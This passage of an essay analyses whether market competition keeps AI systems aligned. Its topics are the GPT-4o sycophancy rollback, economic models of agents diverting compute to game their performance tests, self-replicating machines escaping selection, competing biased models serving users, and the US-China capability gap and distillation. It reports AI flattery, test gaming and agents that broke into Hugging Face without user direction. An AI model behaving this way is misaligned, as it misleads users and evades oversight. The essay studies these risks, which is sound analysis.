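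Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.3 points ahead. Training favours the frank answer until ratings make up 40% of the total score, and flattery beyond that. A developer could therefore add a little more user feedback several times without trouble, then get a very different model after the next small increase.

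Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, though none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it, a decision the company later called wrong. OpenAI also admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

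The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and started restoring the old version the next day. It acted quickly because the fault was obvious, and user feedback helped alert it. Milder flattery that most users enjoyed and few noticed might have lasted much longer.

Competition may have made the mistake more likely, since a company that fears losing subscribers has more reason to value their approval. But OpenAI doesn't mention competition in its account, and a monopolist could make the same mistake if it measured success by ratings. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when users seem happy.

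The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a common problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews the research on sycophancy, including a study by Cheng and colleagues which found that AI systems giving personal advice approve of users' actions more often than humans do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. The review also covers earlier work by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to want.

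Later models still flatter people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined conversations about 30 tasks with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated each conversation from 1 to 9 on two measures of sycophancy, and the average ratings across the two models showed sycophancy on both measures.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested several generations of Google's Gemini models and found a low average sycophancy score of 1.60 over 8,830 responses. More sycophantic answers tended to be less truthful, with a correlation of 0.40. But the same AI judge gave both ratings at once, and 94% of the answers got the best score for truthfulness, so the link may partly reflect how that judge works.

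These studies use different tasks and scales, so their results can't be used to rank the companies. They do suggest that years of competition haven't removed flattery. Demand for flattery probably varies by type of customer. A business loses money when a model praises a faulty plan, whereas someone looking for comfort may be happy to keep paying for flattery.

### When prices discourage misbehaviour

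Markets can also influence AI systems through wages and profits, without any customer judging how a model behaves. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this effect. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, but the paper gives his own views.

Each firm in the model hands its computing power to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts the rest to a task of its own, such as gaming the tests that measure its performance. The firm's owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the computing power. The agent values the firm's profits as well as its own task, and each extra unit of computing power adds less to its own task than the one before. It therefore diverts power until

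m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left-hand side is the expected gain from one more unit of useful work, where a is the computing power doing useful work, Y is output, γ measures how much output depends on AI, and m is the share of income that firms expect to keep after any disaster. The right-hand side is the gain from one more unit of diversion, where b is the computing power already diverted, ψ is the weight the agent puts on its own task, and b₀ determines how quickly that task becomes less rewarding.

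When AI agents divert effort from useful work, that work becomes scarcer and more valuable. Firms also want fewer workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. In Pinter's main example, if every agent halved its useful work, the gain from one more unit would rise by 74%. Scarcity alone would raise it by 59%, and a 13% fall in wages accounts for the rest. An agent that cares about profits then has more reason to return to useful work.

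The risk of a shared disaster weakens this discipline. The more computing power agents divert in total, the more likely a disaster that harms every firm, such as an attack that spreads through shared systems. A disaster destroys much of the firms' income but doesn't affect the agents' scores on their own tasks. So when agents expect a disaster, profits matter less to them and they divert more, which makes the disaster more likely.

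These expectations can be self-fulfilling. Pinter's main example has three equilibria, and the chances of disaster and expected incomes below follow from his formulas.

| Computing power diverted | Chance of a disaster | Expected income, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 16% |
| 87% | 99% | 1.5% |

The agents have the same goals in all three rows, but they expect different amounts of diversion from one another. The middle equilibrium is unstable. If agents expect slightly less than 35% diversion, their choices move towards 3%, and if they expect slightly more, towards 87%.

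Agents with misaligned goals may also behave perfectly well. In the example, ψ is 0.023. If ψ were below about 0.017, no agent would divert anything, because useful work would always benefit them more. If ψ were above about 0.027, only the equilibrium with very high diversion would remain. A small change in the agents' goals could therefore cause a sudden collapse.

Pinter chose these numbers to illustrate the possibility, and they are extreme, since a disaster destroys 99% of output. The feedback also depends on the agents keeping their scores after the disaster. If a disaster reduced scores and profits by the same proportion, it wouldn't make diversion more attractive.

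To get more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four AI models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for three sets of estimates each about 10,000 hypothetical software firms over one year. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of computing power and that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. None of these estimates leads to a second equilibrium with high diversion.

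This is very weak evidence that the danger is small. The AI models supplied the low rates of diversion, and nobody has checked those rates against data on real firms. AI models may also be poor judges of how often AI systems misbehave. Some of their less likely scenarios were much worse, and two of the 36 implied chances of a common loss of about 68% and 83%. Pinter suggests estimating the model from data on how agents actually use computing power.

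The model also complicates Rinehart's argument that competition funds alignment tools. Firms can buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for fake work. But if every firm buys more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes some of the benefit. Starting from the amounts firms would choose for themselves, it is more reliable for all of them to move a little spending from computing power to verification. Individual firms don't do enough of this because much of the benefit from a lower risk of disaster goes to others.

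Pinter also considers what happens when one AI system controls the agents at many firms. Such a system would account for the risk that its diversion creates for all those firms, which encourages useful work. But it would also account for the higher wages the firms pay when it does more useful work, which discourages that work. By Pinter's formula, the wage effect is larger at the AI models' central estimates, so dividing the firms among more controllers would reduce diversion. At the first equilibrium in the table, the risk of disaster matters more, so fewer controllers would be safer.

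The model leaves out the most direct kind of market discipline, because firms in it can't switch to a supplier whose agents divert less, nor can they pit several AI models against one another. Pinter suggests that later work add a choice between suppliers.

### When machines choose what to produce

Prices in Pinter's model affect AI agents' behavior but not their goals. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, let the market affect which goals survive and find a much worse outcome.

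Their economy consists of machines that use electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software sets the split between the two and copies itself onto every new machine. To keep the economy going, each machine needs to make only one copy of itself, so everything else it produces can go to people. Occasionally, a small error in the software leads a machine to make slightly more than one copy. People can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

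If buyers understand the machines' software perfectly, prices can keep machines that copy themselves too much from spreading. Those machines become worthless, so firms have no reason to give them enough electricity to spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, all machines get the same electricity, and the ones that copy themselves more become more common. Eventually the machines produce only more machines, and people have nothing to consume.

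The surprising result concerns the cases in between. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine made to within 0.1. A normal machine makes one copy, so it never measures above 1.1, and buyers can safely reject anything higher. Suppose also that the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as the error approaches 0.1.

A faulty machine that makes 1.03 copies on average measures above 1.1 about 4.5% of the time. If buyers scrap its copies whenever this happens, its line dies out. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies measures above 1.1 only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% per generation even if buyers scrap everything they detect. Ely and Szentes show that unless measurement is perfect, some small enough error can always spread in this way.

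Better measurement still greatly slows the growth of faulty lines. In this example, the fastest-growing one doubles in about 140 generations, but it would take about 14,000 if measurements were ten times as accurate. The result also depends on very large measurement errors being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would measure above 1.1 about 5% of the time, and scrapping those copies would eliminate its line.

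*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which also models natural selection among AI systems, finds that selection may take many human generations if the type it favours starts out rare or has only a small advantage. Early tests of AI systems can therefore mislead people, because the alignment they see at first may differ considerably from what lasts.

Ely and Szentes's model assumes that software copies itself and nobody can change it, which is its weakest assumption as a description of today's market. Developers currently decide which models to train and which to withdraw. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even a ruthless market needn't favour selfish AI when intelligent people choose the traits they want, such as obedience and lack of aggression. It compares this selection to domestication, but accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could become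 a grave danger.

Domestication works well for traits that people can recognise and choose deliberately. In April 2025, OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy, but its users' ratings probably rewarded it, and for a few days the ratings affected the model's behaviour more than the rules did.

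## Whether competition among differently misaligned models can serve the user

A user who distrusts one AI model can consult another or switch to it. If the models are biased in different ways, their biases may partly cancel, and the user could get good advice even if no developer has built an aligned model. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), in which alignment means alignment with the user, gives conditions under which this happens.

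### The game and its main condition

The game has one user and several companies, each with its own AI model. The user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts that are available to the models but not to her. The companies also care which action she takes, and may prefer a different one than she does.

Each company first fixes how its model will converse, meaning what the model will reveal given what it knows and what the user has written so far. The user sees how every model converses and decides how to question the models. After the conversations, she takes the action that looks best. The companies anticipate this, so they compete by choosing what their models will tell her. Collina and colleagues ask how well she does in every Nash equilibrium among the companies, compared with using a single model whose developer shared her goals exactly.

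The answer depends on the market alignment condition, which says that some weighted mix of the companies' goals comes close to the user's own. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to company i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

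|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible set of facts. The number ε is the largest error in the match. Nobody has to know the weights or calculate the mix, which only has to exist. Adding a company can't break the condition, because its weight can be zero.

### Two drug companies and a doctor

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models, each of which favours the drugs of the company behind it. The numbers below are invented for illustration. There are two drugs, A and B, made by different companies, and each patient does better on one of them. Both companies want patients to get the right drug, but each cares more about selling its own.

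| Prescription | Value to the doctor | To company A | To company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, the better one for this patient | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Drug A, when B would be better | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Drug B, the better one for this patient | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Drug B, when A would be better | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Both companies are badly misaligned with the doctor. Company A, for example, gets 0.6 when a patient wrongly receives its drug and 0.4 when a patient rightly receives the other one. But each company's extra gain from a sale equals the other's loss, so the average of the two matches the doctor's values in every row. The condition therefore holds with weights of one half, c = 0 and ε = 0.

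Suppose drug A is better for 60% of patients, and only the models can identify which ones. A doctor without advice would prescribe A to everybody and expect 0.54. If company A has the only model, it can recommend its own drug every time, which leaves her at 0.54. If company B has the only model, it can recommend drug B to every patient who needs it and to two-thirds of those who don't. Half of its recommendations of B are then right, which is just enough for the doctor to follow them, so she again expects 0.54 and gains nothing from either monopolist's advice.

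Now suppose the doctor can test both models and use the better one. If every patient gets drug A, company A expects 0.84 and company B expects 0.24. Company B would get 0.64 if patients received the right drugs, so it offers honest advice and the doctor switches to its model. Company A can't get her to switch back by offering less honest advice, and she gets the full 0.7.

The same reasoning works wherever the two companies start. Whenever the doctor expects less than 0.7, the companies' average is also below 0.7, and honest advice would raise that average to 0.7. At least one company would therefore gain by switching to honest advice, so an arrangement that leaves the doctor worse off can't last.

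This requires the companies to take each other into account. In another example from the paper, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge whose values are exactly the sum of theirs. If each adviser behaves as though the other didn't exist, the judge expects 1.67 out of a possible 2, even when she combines what both tell her. She would get the same result by convicting everybody without any advice.

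### The three theorems

The first theorem covers a user who consults all the models. If a perfectly aligned model could tell her exactly which action is best, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that model. The theorem needs this condition because once she knows exactly which action is best, it doesn't matter who told her. If a company could give her only part of the answer, her choice might depend on what the other models added, and the doctor's example would apply less directly.

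The second theorem relaxes this by having the user behave more mechanically. After each message she honestly reports how good every option looks, and at the end she usually, but not always, picks the best-looking one. A perfectly aligned model then only has to give her a rough idea of how good each option is. The theorem also assumes that her information and the models' information overlap, so having one makes the other less useful.

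The guarantee is weak in practice because it requires extremely long conversations. By the paper's formula, a user with two options would need more than 10¹⁹ rounds to be guaranteed a result within 0.5 of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations could need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

In the third theorem, the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one, like the doctor above or a hospital that signs a contract after a trial period. She again does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. This version needs no assumption about how much she could learn from such a model. It also most resembles how organisations buy software.

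### Is the condition realistic?

Companies that sell competing products can satisfy the condition, as in the doctor's example. Collina and colleagues suggest that it could also be satisfied by accident. If every developer tries to align its model with the user and misses in a random direction, the errors tend to cancel when averaged across the models.

The paper gives a formula for how many models would be enough. With ten possible actions, ten possible states of the world and ε = 0.1, a plain average of at least 415 models is good enough with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough with better-chosen weights, but there are only a few dozen serious developers. The formula also assumes that models make independent mistakes, which real ones probably don't.

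Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can match a user better than any single model can. In the first experiment, they had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, with instructions to answer like an ordinary person using common sense. These answers stood in for the user's values. The researchers then had a language model reword the instructions in 100 ways, and treated GPT-4.1-mini's answers under each version as those of a separate, slightly misaligned model. In the second experiment, they used 100 sets of instructions for rating films and compared the results with average human ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating site.

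With all 100 versions available, the best mix had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. Because mean squared error squares each error, this means typical errors were about 31% lower on ETHICS and 50% lower on MovieLens. On average, the best mix used only about 18 versions for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens. The results were similar when the instructions described quite different characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

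The plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single version. If the 100 versions had made independent mistakes, averaging them should have removed most of the error. They evidently shared some mistakes, as expected when one model produces all the answers. On ETHICS, the same model also played the user, so that result is very weak evidence about people.

The third test, which is closer to the real question, used OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to opinion surveys from Americans and nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people in each survey, the best mix of models matched a person's opinions better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved with more models. But these tests measured average error, while the theorems require the error to be small in every case. A mix with low average error could still be badly wrong on an important question.

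Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition, with up to six companies. Each company began with the advice that suited it best, and the user picked one. The other companies then took turns offering advice that was better both for themselves and for the user, until none of them could. The user never did worse than the theorem guarantees, even in the worst equilibrium, and she often did better. In most cases, adding a second company was enough to help her considerably. Real companies may not behave like the simulated ones, however.

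### Many users with different goals

A real model has millions of users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to many users and finds that the result depends on whether companies can treat them differently. A company can give each user different advice through a chatbot that remembers them, but not through an open-weight model, because everybody downloads the same one.

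With personalised models, competition can serve every user under a fairly weak condition. Each company's payoff must be close to a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's goals must be close to a non-negative mix of the companies' parts for that user. Companies then compete separately for each user, and in equilibrium each user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the companies share. Only some of the companies have to meet the condition, and others can join the market without weakening the guarantee.

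Without personalisation, the same condition can leave everyone badly off. Suppose two investors each want to know which of 20 shares will rise. Picking the right one is worth 1 to an investor, and keeping the money in the bank 0.1. A random guess is worth 0.05 on average, so an investor without advice stays out. Company 1 gains 1/3 if investor 1 picks the right share and 2/3 if investor 2 stays out. Company 2 has the opposite preferences.

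If both models reveal nothing, both investors stay out and each company gets a payoff of 2/3. A company that revealed the answer would inform both investors and get only 1/3, so both companies reveal nothing, and the investors get 0.1 instead of 1. With personalised models, company 1 could inform investor 1 alone and raise its payoff to 1. Company 2 could do the same for investor 2, and both investors would learn the answer.

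If the companies can't personalise their models, the condition is stronger, because each company's payoff must itself be close to a non-negative mix of the users' payoffs. This rules out companies that gain when a user is misinformed. If the companies can also reveal everything they know, each user loses at most 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any company gives her. A user to whom every company gives little weight therefore gets little protection. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, for example, she could lose up to 0.4.

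The stronger guarantee is also more fragile, because a new user with different goals can give a company a reason to withhold information from everybody. In one of the paper's examples, this reduces an existing user's payoff from 1 to 2/3. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, treating groups such as liberals or Protestants as users. The error was 30% to 40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker. For the worst-served political group, the multiplier 1/λ was about 7 with the best single model and more than 10,000 with the worst single model. It fell sharply with two or three models. Some groups, including Mormons and Jews, relied heavily on particular models, so one developer's departure could affect them greatly. People who called themselves very conservative were the hardest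 political group to match.

Personalisation also has drawbacks that the theorems leave out. A model that knows its user well can tailor flattery to her as easily as facts, and companies that train for users' approval have a reason to allow this flattery.

### How alike rival models are

The doctor's protection disappears if both companies profit from drug A. Their models then have the same bias, so no mix of the two comes closer to the doctor's goals than either does alone. Both companies can recommend A to everybody, and neither gains by being honest. Adding more companies with the same bias would not help, so the number of rivals matters less than how much they differ and whether they differ in opposite directions.

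Rival models often make the same factual mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the first set, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points.

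Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have suited the job less well, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference. The models in both studies are also from 2025 or earlier.

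Mistakes about facts limit what competition can do, though they differ from biased goals. If no model has learned that a drug is dangerous, even perfectly honest companies can't warn the doctor.

For creative answers, the evidence is less clear. A 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". When they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, the answers reportedly fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, but the models also made many less common comparisons.

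The original study counted two answers as alike if they scored above 0.8 on a measure of similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs expressing clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they answered the same question. But the original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Changing the prompt made answers more varied, which suggests that a user can get some variety from a single model by asking differently.

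Values bear more directly on the market alignment condition, and the results on them conflict. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with several typical human value profiles. Most frontier models came closest to the same profile, which lies outside the normal human range. The study attributes this to training signals that favour the most socially approved values. If every model puts more weight on some value than a user does, no mix of them can match her. The political values that the Chinese state requires of models could have a similar effect on users who can choose only among Chinese models.

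Other studies find large differences between developers. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played games in which they could cooperate. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Anthropic's four frontier models all fell between 69% and 71.5%. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size did. Several models from one company may therefore add little variety, while a new developer with a different training method could add a lot. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also found that models from six developers responded differently when users pushed them to act against their trained values.

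The most relevant study for the doctor's example is *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). It compared how 12 models and 25 physicians answered 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. The models differed considerably in how they weighed a patient's wishes against preventing harm, doing good and being fair, and most stayed within the range of the physicians' priorities.

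Each model was very consistent, though. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The physicians disagreed much more. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A patient who consults one model therefore gets one set of priorities, however much the models on the market differ. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single unchecked model would spread its values to a very large number of patients.

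The differences between developers are encouraging for competition, but they don't establish that the condition holds, because two models can differ greatly and still err in the same direction from what a user wants. Among these studies, only the OpinionQA tests check whether a mix of real models comes close to real people's opinions, and they use models from 2023 or earlier.

### Where the protection ends

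Collusion can undo the result even when the condition holds, because the theorems rule out only changes that one company would make alone. The two drug companies in the table would gain nothing overall by deceiving the doctor, since their combined payoff is highest when she gets honest advice. But if each sale were worth ten times as much to company B as to company A, company B could pay company A to recommend drug B too. This would leave both companies better off and the doctor worse off.

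The user also has to be able to compare the models. Company B offers honest advice only because the doctor will notice and switch. If she can't tell honest advice from biased advice, Company B gains no customers by being honest. A short trial can miss rare faults, and the doctor may never learn which drug would have worked better.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a user who is unrealistically good at using AI models and drawing the right conclusions from them. They also assume that companies can't change a model after the user has chosen it. Their reason is that training takes time and money, but OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o changed a model people were already using. A company could behave honestly during a trial and change its model after the contract is signed.

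Even when competition works, it protects only the user. The theorems apply equally to a fraudster's goals, so the variety among models that helps the doctor can also help people who want to do harm. If one developer offers a model that serves fraudsters perfectly, the condition holds for them with all the weight on that model, and the other developers' refusals make no difference. If every developer refuses, their shared bias against fraud protects the public, even though it is misalignment relative to the fraudster's goals.

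The theorems don't cover a system that escapes human control either. In the game, an AI model can affect the world only by giving information to a user, who then decides what to do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without waiting for a user to decide. Hugging Face hadn't chosen those agents, so being able to switch to a rival's model would not have helped it.

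## How Chinese developers change the risk

Chinese AI developers compete fiercely with one another, though people who talk about a race with China often treat the country as one competitor. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models on the Chinese market and thinks the industry might stay unprofitable until 2030, partly because of a price war.

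Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI out of their other businesses, and they are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai don't have these resources. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* explains that they have to keep releasing new models to raise money. They would therefore have a reason to hurry even if every American developer stopped.

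The Chinese government's aims don't always suit the country's AI companies. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it in order to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In July President Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI, while speakers on the Trivium China Podcast expected his government to restrict which models could go abroad.

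### How far behind they are

A lead of seven months normally means that the best Chinese models do about as well as the best American ones did seven months earlier. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap, and calls the time China will take to reach today's American level the forward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap may not be seven months, and because it is a forecast, it is much less certain.

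Epoch AI puts the average backward-looking gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) gives each model a single ability score and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

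DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private one that CAISI built, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, or the private test may cover skills that the model lacks.

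The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda too, and that the agency found a widening gap while the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one.

Other measures make the race look much closer. The 3% gap in Mint's headline is between DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench test and an Anthropic model's 83.4. If those are percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek made about 14% more mistakes. Percentage gaps also shrink as both models near the maximum score, even if one stays months behind.

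Rankings can change within weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that K3's successor ranked fourth in October, three points behind the leader. The lag in months, averaged over several releases, is a better guide than any single ranking.

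The gap also depends on the skill. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. By November 2026 the overall trend seemed about to reverse, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

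### What followers gain from the leader

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, who blocks the wind. This "drafting" includes copying as well as several other advantages of being second.

Distillation, the most controversial form, means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million, including 151 million by Alibaba. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* had argued that independent developers distil because they lack good data, while the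 technology giants can draw on their own users. The accusation against Alibaba suggests that some giants find distillation useful too.

Followers also learn which methods work. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, several other developers soon built their own reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Efficiency gains spread the same way. ChinaTalk adds that training data and practice tasks sold to the leading laboratories at a premium are often sold more widely, and for far less, some months later.

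Chinese companies depend more directly on American chips, which they rent in other countries, smuggle or buy legally in weaker versions. Mint cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that chips rented abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled ones a further fifth. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to rented servers there over the internet could have taken months.

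It isn't clear how much distillation contributes. Beren (2026) says in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that it mostly gives a model a head start, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the campaigns that Anthropic described had a very mixed effect. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's design.

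A recent delay suggests that distillation matters to at least some developers. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, and a source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This evidence comes from one anonymous source and concerns only one model. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds.

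An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres abroad to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that blocking distillation would first slow updates to existing models, while limits on rented computing power would do more to delay the next flagships. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and losing all of that rented power could lengthen the time between its main releases from six months to a year or more. The rule may affect Z.ai and DeepSeek less because they have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

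### What an American slowdown would do to the lead

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated how Chinese developers would fare if the United States slowed down. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. That figure is based on release dates, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author therefore thinks the true American lead is about two months longer.

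The Institute for Progress calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates, from a small number of experiments, that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the leaders.

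If each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, then each of the four doublings in a sixteenfold advantage is worth 3.25 months. Distillation is then worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, the United States limits the inputs to AI development, for example by capping computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. The table applies the 3.25-month rule to cuts in American computing power.

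| Computing power that US laboratories give up | Advantage left | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half of it | Lead if distillation always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

American developers would stay ahead even if they gave up half of their computing power, and ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such limits would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. By the same rule, China would fall another 1.3 months behind if it lost a quarter of its own computing power.

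Many safety measures would shorten the lead by far less than that. OpenAI's extra monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, and even if it covered everything the company did, it would shorten the lead by less than a month. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar point about proposed laws, many of which would only require large companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help somebody hack critical infrastructure.

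In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. The best Chinese model is currently about seven months behind the best public American model and nine months behind the best internal one. If American companies delayed each release by an extra six months, and Chinese developers depended entirely on released models, the Chinese developers would fall 15 months behind the best internal model. If they didn't depend on released models at all, they would stay nine months behind the best internal model but be only one month behind the best public one.

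ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or perhaps widen. It accepts that American companies would lose some revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals. It concludes that the United States could regulate without first getting China's agreement.

The most important objection is that distillation isn't the only possible explanation for why the observed gap is about seven months, 6.5 months shorter than the 13 that computing power alone predicts. Chinese engineers may do more with fewer chips, in which case they would keep advancing when the leader slowed down. ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with fewer chips to innovate faster. That's plausible as a general rule, but it doesn't establish how much of the 6.5 months comes from distillation.

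Measures already in force may also provide some of the benefits of ChinaTalk's proposals. If Anthropic and OpenAI have really stopped most distillation, holding models back would take less away from Chinese developers. The American lead should then grow even if models aren't held back, which would give American developers more room to slow down.

The 3.25-month rule could fail altogether if AI systems start doing most AI research. A small advantage might then compound, and a country that restricted automated research while its rival didn't could lose its lead much faster than the table implies. Dario Amodei warned in his essay on pacing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

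Holding models back would do little to prevent accidents that happen before release, such as the Hugging Face attack. It would also leave a few companies with private use of systems far stronger than anyone else's, which would increase the danger of concentrated power.

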